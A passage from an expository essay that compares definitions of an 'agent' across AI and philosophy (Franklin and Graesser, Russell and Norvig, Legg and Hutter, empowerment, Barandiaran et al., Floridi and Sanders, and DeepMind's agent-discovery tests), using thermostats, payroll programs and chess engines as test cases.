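The payroll program fails two clauses of the definition. It senses the world through the file of hours and salaries and, loosely speaking, acts on it by writing payslips, but one month's payslips do not normally affect the next month's file from the personnel department. It also does not act over time, since it runs once and then, in Franklin and Graesser's phrase, "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. They expect at least one of these conditions to rule out most ordinary programs, however broadly one defines an environment.

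A thermostat satisfies every clause of Franklin and Graesser's definition. It is in a room, senses the temperature, and switches on the boiler, which changes the temperature it senses a few minutes later. It does this for years, in pursuit of its one built-in aim. Franklin and Graesser accept that the thermostat is therefore an agent, and they say the same of a bacterium. They write that anyone who proposes a definition risks strange results in extreme cases.

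Franklin and Graesser's definition excludes the payroll program because of how the company has set it up, and a routine change could make it an agent. In connection with IBM's definition, they ask what would happen if the program called itself on a certain day of the month. Suppose it does, and that it also works out tax from the year's running total, which it writes to a ledger one month and reads back the next. Its output now affects its later input, and a timer keeps it going. This is enough if a program that sleeps for 30 days out of 31 counts as acting "over time", and it would be odd to say it doesn't when the thermostat is also idle most of the time.

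This isn't necessarily a fault. Franklin and Graesser say that tasks don't define software agents. A spell checker that runs when someone asks for it is typically not an agent, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might well be. Both may use the same dictionary and find the same errors, but they are connected to their environment differently, so the second can change a word while its user is looking elsewhere.

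Applying the other definitions to the same two systems gives mixed results:

| Definition | Thermostat | Payroll program |
|---|---|---|
| Brustoloni | Agent, of the simplest kind | Not an agent, because it is software |
| Smith, Cypher and Spohrer | Not an agent, because it is not software | Not an agent, because it does not persist |
| Russell and Norvig | Agent | Agent, if reading a file counts as perceiving |
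| Maes | Unclear whether a room is complex enough | Unclear, as Franklin and Graesser note |
| Hayes-Roth | Agent only if comparing two temperatures is reasoning | Not an agent, because it does not run continuously |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak or strong | Not an agent, because it has no communication language | Not an agent, because it never takes the initiative |
| IBM | Not an agent, because it is not software | Depends on what "some degree of independence" means |
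| Coen | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Franklin and Graesser | Agent | Not an agent |

Some of these verdicts depend on details that seem minor. A digital thermostat that runs a small program, for example, would meet the requirement that an agent be software. Franklin and Graesser also challenge Wooldridge and Jennings's definition with a payroll program that has a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language. The program would have some claim to social ability, but it would still wait for the clerk's input. Botti lists social capability among the features that distinguish an intelligent agent from a mere program, then illustrates the simple model of such an agent with a thermostat, which doesn't communicate with other agents. The slip is easy to make because a thermostat so clearly senses and acts.

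The chatbot fails Franklin and Graesser's definition for the same two reasons as the payroll program. It stops after one reply, and that reply does not affect any message it receives later. The chess engine meets the definition for the length of a game, since its moves help determine the positions it faces next. The coding system meets it more clearly, since it edits a file, runs a test, reads the result and continues for days without the person who asked for the software having to supply each input.

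### Why planning marks a subclass

Franklin and Graesser wanted to define the broadest class of agents first and add restrictions afterwards. They modelled this approach on mathematics, where one defines a topological space, then defines particular kinds by adding properties, and proves theorems about spaces that have several of those properties. Similarly, one could define an autonomous agent and then speak of planning agents, mobile agents or mobile planning agents, provided that "planning" and "mobile" are also defined.

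They take one such classification from Brustoloni. A regulation agent, such as a thermostat or the processes that keep body temperature steady, reacts to each input as it arrives and always has a response available. It neither plans nor learns. A planning agent works out what to do, and may do so by searching for a solution, adapting one from an earlier case, or using operations research (the mathematics of scheduling and allocation) or randomising algorithms. An adaptive agent both plans and learns.

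Franklin's later paper gives a clearer reason for leaving planning out of the basic definition. Every agent needs some way to select its next action, but planning is only one way to do it. Sumpy uses layers of simple behaviours, one of them controlled by fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth. Virtual Mattie uses a network in which possible behaviours compete. Another program of the period, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld's Softbot, planned its actions on the internet. If the definition required planning, Softbot would qualify as an agent and Sumpy would not, even though both sense and change a computer system in pursuit of a goal.

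Franklin also has a practical reason not to regard planning as the mark of a better agent. Building an internal model of the environment is difficult and takes a lot of resources. Where an agent can check its environment frequently instead, doing so usually takes fewer resources and works better. Sumpy, for example, can list a directory again instead of predicting its contents. Checking again doesn't help when mistakes are irreversible, such as deleting the wrong file. How much an agent should plan therefore seems to depend on its environment, so planning is a poor requirement to place on all agents.

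Brustoloni's three classes, however, leave out agents that learn but do not plan. His adaptive agents do both, so a thermostat that adjusts its switching points from experience, without comparing future courses of action, fits none of the classes. Franklin and Graesser also suggest classifying agents by separate yes-or-no divisions, which accommodate the thermostat because planning and learning can vary independently.

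They offer a longer list of nine properties for picking out subclasses. Every agent in their sense has the first four:

- Reactive: it responds in good time to changes in the environment.
- Autonomous: it exercises control over its own actions.
- Goal-oriented: it does not simply act in response to the environment.
- Temporally continuous: it is a continuously running process.

The other five properties are optional. An agent may communicate, learn from experience, move from one machine to another, act without a script, or have a believable personality and emotional state. This allows 32 combinations, from a simple regulator with none of these properties to a program with all five.

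The list conflicts with their verdict on the thermostat. They explain goal-orientation as doing more than responding to the environment, but a thermostat only responds to its environment, as do Brustoloni's regulation agents. Either the thermostat lacks one of the four properties or having a goal requires less than the list states. The definition itself requires only an agenda, and Franklin's account of drives gives the thermostat one, so the list's explanation of goal-orientation is probably too strict. The conflict matters because many people would use "goal-oriented" to exclude thermostats.

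### Is the definition too wide?

Franklin and Graesser acknowledge that their class of agents, which includes thermostats, bacteria and schoolteachers, is no doubt too large to be useful as it stands. A buyer, a programmer or a regulator learns almost nothing about what a system can do from knowing that it belongs to this class. A theorem or safety rule that holds for every member would have to hold for the thermostat, so it is unlikely to be very informative about Virtual Mattie.

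Franklin and Graesser narrow their broad definition by adding properties until the class is small enough for the purpose at hand. Someone interested in software that learns its user's habits can study communicative, learning agents and ignore thermostats. They restate several rival definitions as subclasses, so Hayes-Roth's agents become reasoning agents, Wooldridge and Jennings's become communicative agents, and IBM's become task-specific agents. On this view, much of the disagreement over what an agent is becomes a choice of which kind to study.

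The restatements lose some of the original meaning, though. Reducing IBM's definition to "task-specific" drops its main point, which was acting for a user, and the label also fits Sumpy. The added properties can also be as vague as the word "agent". The payroll program with a primitive communication language is a borderline case of "communicative", just as the original program is a borderline case of "agent" once it has a timer and a ledger. The list of properties has no obvious end. In lecture slides, Gini (2019) adds veracity (an agent does not knowingly communicate false information), benevolence (it tries to do what others ask of it) and rationality (it acts to achieve its goals and does not defeat them), then asks students whether a thermostat, a payroll program and a spell checker are agents.

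Russell and Norvig answer the objection differently, by treating "agent" as a tool for analysing systems. Their example in *Intelligent Agents* is a clock, which is even simpler than a thermostat. Most clocks have no sensors, so their history of percepts is empty, but one can still describe a clock as a degenerate agent that nearly always does the right thing by moving its hands. It shows the wrong time after its owner flies from California to Australia, but it is not at fault because it cannot perceive the journey. A mechanism that changes the time on the right date would improve the clock's behaviour, but the intelligence would be the builder's.

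Whether a thermostat is autonomous depends on the definition of autonomy. For Russell and Norvig, a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. A program that looks up its actions in a complete ready-made table therefore has no autonomy, even though it consults everything it has perceived, because its designer has worked out every response in advance. A thermostat's rule is a very short table of this kind, so by this standard it has no autonomy either. Franklin and Graesser call it an autonomous agent because it operates without help. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that "autonomous" more commonly describes machines that are not under a human's immediate control, and say that they mean something stronger.

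David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* takes the same approach. Its section *Agents* counts the wind, gravity and a lamp as things that act in an environment, and treats whether an agent has preferences as a modelling assumption. One application may model a dog as having preferences, while another may leave them out. An excerpt from the second edition includes thermostats among agents, but says that an agent acts intelligently only if it suits its actions to its circumstances and goals and takes both short-term and long-term consequences into account. A thermostat can therefore be an agent without acting intelligently, and planning ahead is relevant to how well an agent acts.

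Treating "agent" as a tool answers the complaint about thermostats, since nobody has to use the term where it doesn't help. But it doesn't answer the colleague's question about how agents differ from programs, because on this view any program can be an agent and the only question is whether calling it one is useful. Franklin and Graesser quote Russell and Norvig's remark with approval, and repeat it when they discuss whether all the scheduling programs at a site might form a single agent. Yet their own definition is meant to separate agents from programs, and it settles whether the payroll program is an agent.

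The definition had to separate Sumpy from the payroll program, and it does so with two conditions that someone can check. Counting thermostats as agents does little harm for that purpose. The thermostat objection is much stronger against anyone who uses the definition to claim that a system is sophisticated because it is an agent.

### When the textbook added persistence

Russell and Norvig's best-known definition of an agent is one of the least demanding. In the second chapter of their textbook's 1995 edition, *Intelligent Agents*, they define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" using sensors to perceive its environment and effectors to act on it. Later editions also contain a longer list of attributes, including persistence, which the 1995 edition lacks. In the corresponding passage of the 1995 edition's first chapter, they call an agent "just something that perceives and acts".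 Mediagust's *Acting Rationally* (2019) reproduces that passage without attribution.

Russell and Norvig discuss duration in 1995 but don't make it a condition for being an agent. They want to judge an agent's performance over the long run, such as a shift or a lifetime, because measuring only the first hour would reward a cleaner that starts fast and does little afterwards. They also outline an agent program that receives one percept each time it is called, updates its memory and returns one action. The memory persists between calls, but the program need not run in the meantime. Their account would therefore not disqualify the payroll program for stopping between runs, which is Franklin and Graesser's complaint about it.

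The second edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2003, is the first to mention persistence. It defines an agent as "just something that acts", and says that people expect computer agents to have other attributes that distinguish them from mere programs: operating under autonomous control, perceiving the environment, "persisting over a prolonged time period", adapting to change, and being able to take on another's goals. Smith, Cypher and Spohrer had required persistence nine years earlier, and by 2003 Franklin and Graesser had also made acting over time part of their definition. The new passage also moves perceiving from the definition into the list of expectations. It does not say that an agent must have all of these attributes.

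Later editions kept the broader definition in their second chapter but replaced "effectors" with "actuators". Arundel Notes' *Russell Norvig Chapter 02* quotes this later wording. Rickard (2023), in *Norvig's Agent Definition*, wrongly dates it to 1995, but the error is harmless because the two words mean much the same. Dating the persistence passage to 1995 would be more serious, because it would make a definition that any clock can satisfy appear to require lasting, adaptable systems.

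The list changed again in the third edition of 2010. Its first chapter, *Introduction*, keeps persistence but replaces taking on another's goals with the expectation that agents "create and pursue goals". The fourth edition's *What Is AI?* has the same wording. The coding system meets the older expectation when it accepts a request for software. It meets the newer one only if goals that serve the request, such as repairing a failing test, count as goals it has created. A thermostat never creates a goal, though it arguably takes on another's whenever a resident turns the dial.

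## The agent and its environment in mathematics, from 1998

Whether a payroll program "perceives" the file it reads depends on how the word is defined. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who study programs that learn from rewards, avoid the question by describing an agent and its environment in a few symbols. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out this now widely used scheme in their 1998 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. Other researchers used similar symbols to measure how intelligent a system is and how much control it has. But these measures don't show which systems are agents, and in 2009 three researchers argued that a loop between a system and its surroundings is not enough to make the system an agent.

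### The reinforcement learning loop

At step t, the agent receives the state of the environment, sₜ, and chooses an action, aₜ. One step later it receives a reward, rₜ₊₁, and a new state, sₜ₊₁, and chooses again. The reward is a number, and the agent's goal is to collect as much of it as possible. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use a more general version, in which the agent may see only part of the environment. In each cycle, the agent receives an observation o and a reward r, then takes an action a, producing a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on. The policy π gives the probability of the next action given the whole history so far. The environment is a function μ that gives the probability of the next observation and reward.

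Their example is a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. A player who guesses correctly keeps both coins. If the coins are fair, guessing one head wins half the time and earns 50 cents a round on average, while guessing none or two earns 25 cents. A player who keeps count may discover that the coins are biased and change the guess. The guess affects only the reward, not how the coins land, but the reward is part of what the player perceives, so the player's actions still affect its perceptions.

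The reward also lets the tester change the task without changing the agent, much as a trainer can use the same treats to teach a dog different tricks. Legg and Hutter point out that building a goal into an agent limits it to that goal, and that explaining a goal in words doesn't work well even with a dog.

The loop describes how the agent and the environment interact, but not how either works. Legg and Hutter say that π could be an algorithm that prints the digits of √e, or a person pressing keys. A function that ignores its history and always gives the same output therefore counts as an agent, although it perceives nothing. If used as a definition of an agent, the loop is about as broad as Russell and Norvig's definition.

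### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and concluded that most of them describe an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula for the "universal intelligence" of a policy:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ in the set E.

- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
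- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy π can expect in the environment μ. The limit of 1 keeps the total finite without the usual discounting of later rewards.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

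Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of reference computer is also a difficulty, because it can affect which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference computers.

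A chess engine scores badly on this measure. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess superbly and could do nothing else. Chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue gets little reward in the other environments. It scores below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

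Planning affects the score only through the rewards it brings. In another of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest and get a small reward, or climb and get none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next step whatever it does, and gets a larger reward. Over two steps, climbing brings more than five times as much reward as resting, so an agent that looks two steps ahead does better than one that looks only at the next reward. But a program that always outputs "climb" gets as much reward as the best planner, because the choice at the top makes no difference. The planner would do better over many environments, but one still can't tell from the score whether a particular system planned.

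No program can compute K for every environment, so Υ can't be calculated exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe Υ as computable only asymptotically, so a practical test has to approximate it. Legg and Hutter suggest, for example, generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by complexity.

Even an exact value would not show whether a system is an agent. A policy that acts at random still scores above zero, since some environments give rewards regardless of its actions, and the measure sets no minimum score for agency. This is acceptable in a measure of intelligence, because Legg and Hutter, like Sutton and Barto, start with something they already call an agent and ask how well it does.

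### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a quantity that is closer to the question of what an agent is. They called it empowerment, and it measures how much a system's actions can affect what it later senses. The loop becomes a communication channel, in which the system sends a message by acting and receives it through its own sensors. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the n-step version:

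𝔈ₙ = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading after the last of them. I is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the reading. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel.

A robot on a large open grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Its sensor shows which cell it is in, and its moves never fail. In one step it can reach five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In two steps it has 25 possible sequences of actions, but many of them end in the same place. Left then up ends where up then left does, and left then right ends at the start. That leaves 13 cells, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In a corner, where walls block two of the moves, the robot can reach only three cells in one step,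 so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

The calculation is this easy because nothing on the grid is random. According to *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), the formula in general roughly counts the reachable states, and the result is zero if every action leads to the same state. When actions have uncertain results, the calculation requires a lot of computation, and researchers usually approximate it.

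The payroll program and the chatbot both have an empowerment of 0 bits, since their output does not affect their later input. Empowerment thus quantifies Franklin and Graesser's closed-loop condition. The thermostat has two actions, boiler on and boiler off, and its empowerment depends on the length of a step. Its one-step empowerment is 1 bit if a step lasts long enough for its sensor to register the difference, but 0 if a step lasts one second, because the room's temperature hardly changes in that time.

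Empowerment omits any effect that the system cannot detect. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) states this directly, and *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* gives the example of a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is. The payroll program moves money between accounts but has zero empowerment, so a low value is no evidence that a system is harmless. A camera that swivels to look around a room has positive empowerment although it does not change the room, because empowerment measures how much a system's actions can affect what it later senses.

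The measure also does not depend on what the system actually does. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the measure covers only potential influence. The formula takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions, so the system's own policy does not appear in it. A robot that never moves has the same 2.32 bits as one that explores the grid. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats a hot room and not a cold one, has the same empowerment as a working one. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the interface between a body and its environment.

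Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment to give an agent a motive of its own, which could lead to more complex behaviour, according to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). A robot that seeks empowerment will leave the corner of a grid for the open middle, where it has more options. The measure suits this purpose because it needs no external reward. As a definition of an agent, it includes the closed loop but not a goal.

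Klyubin and colleagues fix the whole sequence of actions in advance and look only at the final state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets the actor watch what happens and adjust, and counts the whole path. On the open grid, counting paths raises the value from 3.70 to 4.64 bits, because all 25 two-step sequences produce different paths. Letting the actor adjust adds nothing here because every action has a predictable result, but it matters when, for example, one of two doors opens at random and the actor can see which.

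### Why a loop may not be enough

A thermostat and the temperature of its room affect each other, so one could just as well calculate the capacity of the channel that starts with the room. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) argue that a definition has to explain why one side of such a loop is the agent, and they propose three conditions.

The individuality condition requires a system to define its own boundary. A table, pen, lamp and computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think robots usually count as individuals for similarly weak reasons: their parts are bolted together and a designer finds the whole useful. They support the condition with a regress argument. If a system needs an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, and the observer is also an agent, something must mark off the observer,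 and so on without end. A living cell stops the regress because its own chemistry builds and repairs the membrane around it.

The next condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be the active source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues consider two ways to make this precise and reject both as general accounts. An agent might be whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and still steers. It might be the side whose changes statistically come first, but someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it interact with the air in almost the same way all the way down. They settle on a weaker idea, which they write in three equations:

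- dS/dt = F(S, E), which describes how the system's state S changes.
- dE/dt = G(S, E), which describes how the environment's state E changes.
- Δp = H(S), which describes how the system changes p, some of the conditions under which the two interact.

The first two equations are symmetrical and hold under a set of background conditions, Q, that includes p. The last equation breaks the symmetry and holds only for certain stretches of time. The diver changes the interaction from standing to free fall by pushing off from the rock. Gravity causes most of the motion after that, but the diver has still acted. Barandiaran and colleagues call this change in the interaction modulation and admit that their account is incomplete.

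Normativity, the remaining condition, is that the system must act according to a goal or norm that comes from its own organisation. A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, but a bacterium can fail to find food. It is not enough for an observer to judge the behaviour by the observer's own standards. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual | Active source | Own norm | Agent |
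|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell in passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full definition treats a system as an agent only with respect to a particular interaction with its environment, so a person who is not an agent in the tremor is still an agent when reaching for a cup. The definition requires a network of processes in which each process depends on another, supports another, and would run down if isolated. The network must also adjust its interaction with the environment in a way that helps keep some of those processes going.

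The thermostat fails because its parts could sit in a drawer for years without running down, a resident sets its standard, and keeping the room at 20 degrees does nothing to keep the thermostat in existence. The chess engine also fails, because losing a game doesn't threaten its organisation. The coding system is slightly harder to judge because notes from one session support the next, but its processes don't depend on one another for survival, and a failing test doesn't endanger it. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that an agent need not be alive, and they mention patterns of brain activity and social habits as other possible self-sustaining networks. But their definition probably excludes all five test systems, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

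Tying norms to self-maintenance also fits some human actions poorly. A smoker who lights a cigarette is clearly acting, although smoking damages the body. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the act maintains a habit, which is one of the networks they allow. That would count the smoker as an agent, but it would make the condition much easier to meet, since many repeated behaviours help to maintain themselves.

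### Agents at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, had taken nearly the opposite approach to boundaries and norms. They wanted to know whether software could do moral good or evil without having a mind, so they needed a definition that software could meet. They define an agent as interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing state), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state).

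A system has these properties only at a level of abstraction, which is the set of features that someone has chosen to observe. In a companion report, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), Floridi and Sanders give the example of a stone. Someone who watches it from ten metres away for ten seconds sees nothing happen, so at that level it is not interactive. Over a longer period it absorbs heat by day, gives it off at night and slowly erodes. They don't regard this dependence on the level as a weakness, because stating the level in advance makes clear which questions an analysis can answer and prevents people from arguing about different things under the same name.

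Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on what the observer records. If the observer records the room temperature, the dial and the switch, the thermostat is interactive, because the switch responds to the temperature and the dial. But it never changes state without a stimulus and never alters its own rule. An observer who cannot see the dial or the resident who turns it sees the thermostat switch on at 19.5 degrees one week and at 17.5 the next, and sometimes sees the switch move when the temperature has not changed. At this level the thermostat seems to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, which makes it an agent.

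Floridi and Sanders describe a similar effect in learning software. To a customer who sees only its behaviour, the software is an agent, but to someone who can read the code, it follows fixed rules and is not adaptable. The program could therefore stop being an agent for its users when the vendor publishes the code. Extra information can also have the opposite effect. They say a pendulum becomes adaptive when the observer includes air resistance, and interactive when the observer also includes its whistling sound. Since they already regard it as autonomous, it then appears to meet all three criteria.

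Making autonomy depend on what someone chooses to observe seems a serious drawback in a definition meant to help decide questions of responsibility. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a program that changes its own code could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Under this definition, the answer has to include a reason for choosing the designer's level or the user's. Floridi and Sanders usefully make the choice explicit, but their three criteria don't provide a reason for it.

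Floridi and Sanders also leave out goals. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, notice this and add normativity from Barandiaran and colleagues, making four conditions that they treat as matters of degree. This weakens both sources' requirements. Wissuchek and Zschech keep normativity but accept goals set by people, which Barandiaran and colleagues do not. They also count affecting the environment as part of interactivity, whereas the short definition by Floridi and Sanders mentions only a response to a stimulus.

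### The thermostat with two boundaries

Floridi and Sanders argue that whether something is an agent depends on what someone observes. Abel and colleagues argue that it depends on the whole reference frame, including where someone draws the boundary between agent and environment. They use a thermostat to illustrate this but do not work through the example.

If the boundary is drawn around the thermostat box on the wall, the input is the room temperature and the output is the position of the switch. A comparison inside the box moves the switch, and the setting of 20 degrees can be treated as the box's goal. By heating the room, the box moves its later readings toward that goal. If one is generous about what counts as a goal, the box meets all four of Abel and colleagues' conditions.

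If the boundary is instead the outer walls of the house, the system includes the box, the boiler and the rooms. With nobody at home, its input is the weather, and its output is warm air and exhaust gas. The indoor temperature becomes an internal state, like a person's body temperature. The house has no noticeable effect on the weather, so the loop with the environment is open, and empowerment falls from up to 1 bit to practically nothing. Abel and colleagues word their last condition in two ways. The house fails the version that requires a system to steer its experience towards its goals, because it cannot steer the weather. It passes the version that only requires a system to select outputs that suit its inputs, because it burns more gas on cold days.

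Abel and colleagues let an observer draw the boundary, so the regress argument of Barandiaran and colleagues counts against their whole approach if it works. The argument is not very convincing here, because a boundary can be a line on a plan, and facts about what crosses it would hold even if nobody had drawn it. Those facts don't have to depend on the observer's own agency.

A better objection is that the box and the house are two different systems. An engine weighs less than the car that contains it, but this doesn't make weight depend on one's point of view. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that a new boundary may pick out a different agent, and reply that their other three conditions also depend on a frame. But if the boundary stays around the box, each condition can be checked. The box's output varies with the temperature, it does not change its switching points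 through experience, and its setting comes from outside, from the resident. The remaining question is which of these properties the word "agent" should require, and that looks more like ambiguity in the word than relativity in the thing it describes.

Abel and colleagues could answer that choosing a frame means choosing what the word requires. Their claim would then be true but less surprising than it first appears, since almost any loosely defined word depends on a frame in that sense. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

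## Tests for telling an agent from a mere device, from 2018

Under Dennett's intentional stance, it makes sense to treat a system as an agent if doing so helps predict its behaviour, but people can disagree about how much help is enough. Since 2018, several overlapping teams with members from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have tried to settle these disagreements by calculation. Their tests either compare predictions of a system's behaviour, change the system's world to see whether it adapts, or score how well it pursues a stated goal.

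### Comparing two predictions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs to outputs and an agent by the goal it pursues. An observer can describe any system in both ways, so they ask which description better predicts what the system did. If x is the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs, then

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

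M_g is the probability of the observed outputs under the agent descriptions, averaged over every goal the tester allows. M_d is the corresponding probability under the device descriptions. The formula assumes that, before any outputs are observed, the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device.

In an invented example, a system makes ten moves on a grid, with four possible moves each time. The agent hypothesis gives each observed move a probability of 0.9, and the device hypothesis gives it 0.25. The likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.25)¹⁰, or about 366,000, so the system is almost certainly an agent. But this device hypothesis is no better than guessing. If it were a simple rule that gave each move a probability of 0.8, the ratio would be only 3.2 and the probability of an agent 76%. The result depends on how well the rival rules predict the moves, as well as on how purposeful the behaviour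 looks.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The agent descriptions allowed for some mistakes in reaching it. Under the device rules, each move depended on the previous move and what was in the square ahead. With 24 combinations of these and four possible moves, there are about 280 trillion fixed rules. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths, so nothing inside the triangle was pursuing a goal.

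| Path | Better description | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Ratio above 200 million |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | Ratio of about 940 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | Ratio of about 98,000 |
| Along the walls, turning at each obstacle | Device | Practically certain |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then off to the green one | Agent, if goals may change | Practically certain |
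| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | 92% |

The roundabout route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and no simple rule explains the route well, so a system can be inefficient and still count as an agent. Neither description fits the random path well. The test has no third option, so the 92% means only that the device rules fit slightly better.

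Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge". The device description, "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither has a clear advantage. They also consider the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, which can play well without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while describing it as an agent takes little more than its goal of winning at go. By the same reasoning, a chess engine, which they don't discuss, is an agent and would be one even if it didn't search.

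The most general version of the test treats every possible program as a device and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program works out the best action for a given goal, so any agent is also a device with a somewhat longer description. The extra length is fixed, which limits how strongly the evidence can favour an agent, however long one watches. To address this, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But then everything may look like an agent, because the agent description is not penalised for the time spent planning, so they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. They give no independent reason for the size of that penalty, and it can affect the result.

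### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object to judging a system only by what it actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The rock is a weak example against Orseau and colleagues, since "stays where it is" is also a very short device description. A better objection is that when a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, a description of its goal can't be much shorter than a statement of the choice.

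Under one definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. The accompanying example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U). In a causal graph, where arrows show direct influence, this is D → X → U. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended 75% of the time and slides the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%.

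Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" for each variable, which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for D is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for X is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for U is how often the cheese is on each side. The tester changes one mechanism, lets the mouse learn about the change (for example, over many trials), and checks whether its decision rule changes. If the cheese is now on the right only 10% of the time, going left succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that switches to going left has adapted because of its choice's consequences, so the tester draws an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. The tester draws no arrow for a mouse that always goes right, although it did equally well before the change.

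The mouse should also respond to changes in the ice, because if it usually slid the opposite way, going left would again be better. The tester then separates ends from means by making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops responding to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and can respond to every change. Few real animals or programs meet these conditions. The procedure can also miscount agents, treating a robot and a human as one agent when they share exactly the same goal.

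Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the tester includes its design process. If someone replaces the boiler with a machine that cools the house, the thermostat still switches it on at 19.5 degrees, and the house gets colder. The thermostat alone does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling machine, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning. A trained policy that no longer changes is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is.

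They consider this an insight, because simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This seems right for automatic training, where the process itself adapts to the environment. It is less informative about the thermostat, because the thermostat's design process includes engineers, who are already agents, and a doorstop would pass the test for the same reason.

Kenton and colleagues do not test a chess engine, but their definition could separate two engines that play ordinary chess identically and search equally far ahead. An engine follows a single policy even though it plays different moves in different positions, so to apply the test, someone would have to change what the moves do, for instance by letting knights jump further. An engine with the ordinary rules written into its code would go on searching under those rules, so it would fail like the thermostat.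 An engine that reads the rules from a file could adapt when someone updated the file.

The test can also reveal influence that a simpler diagram omits. Everitt and others proposed in 2021 that a system recommending online content should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this removes the incentive depends on where the model comes from. If the developers built it from past users' data, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predicted clicks and therefore the system's policy, which means the system is adapting to its influence on people.

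### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

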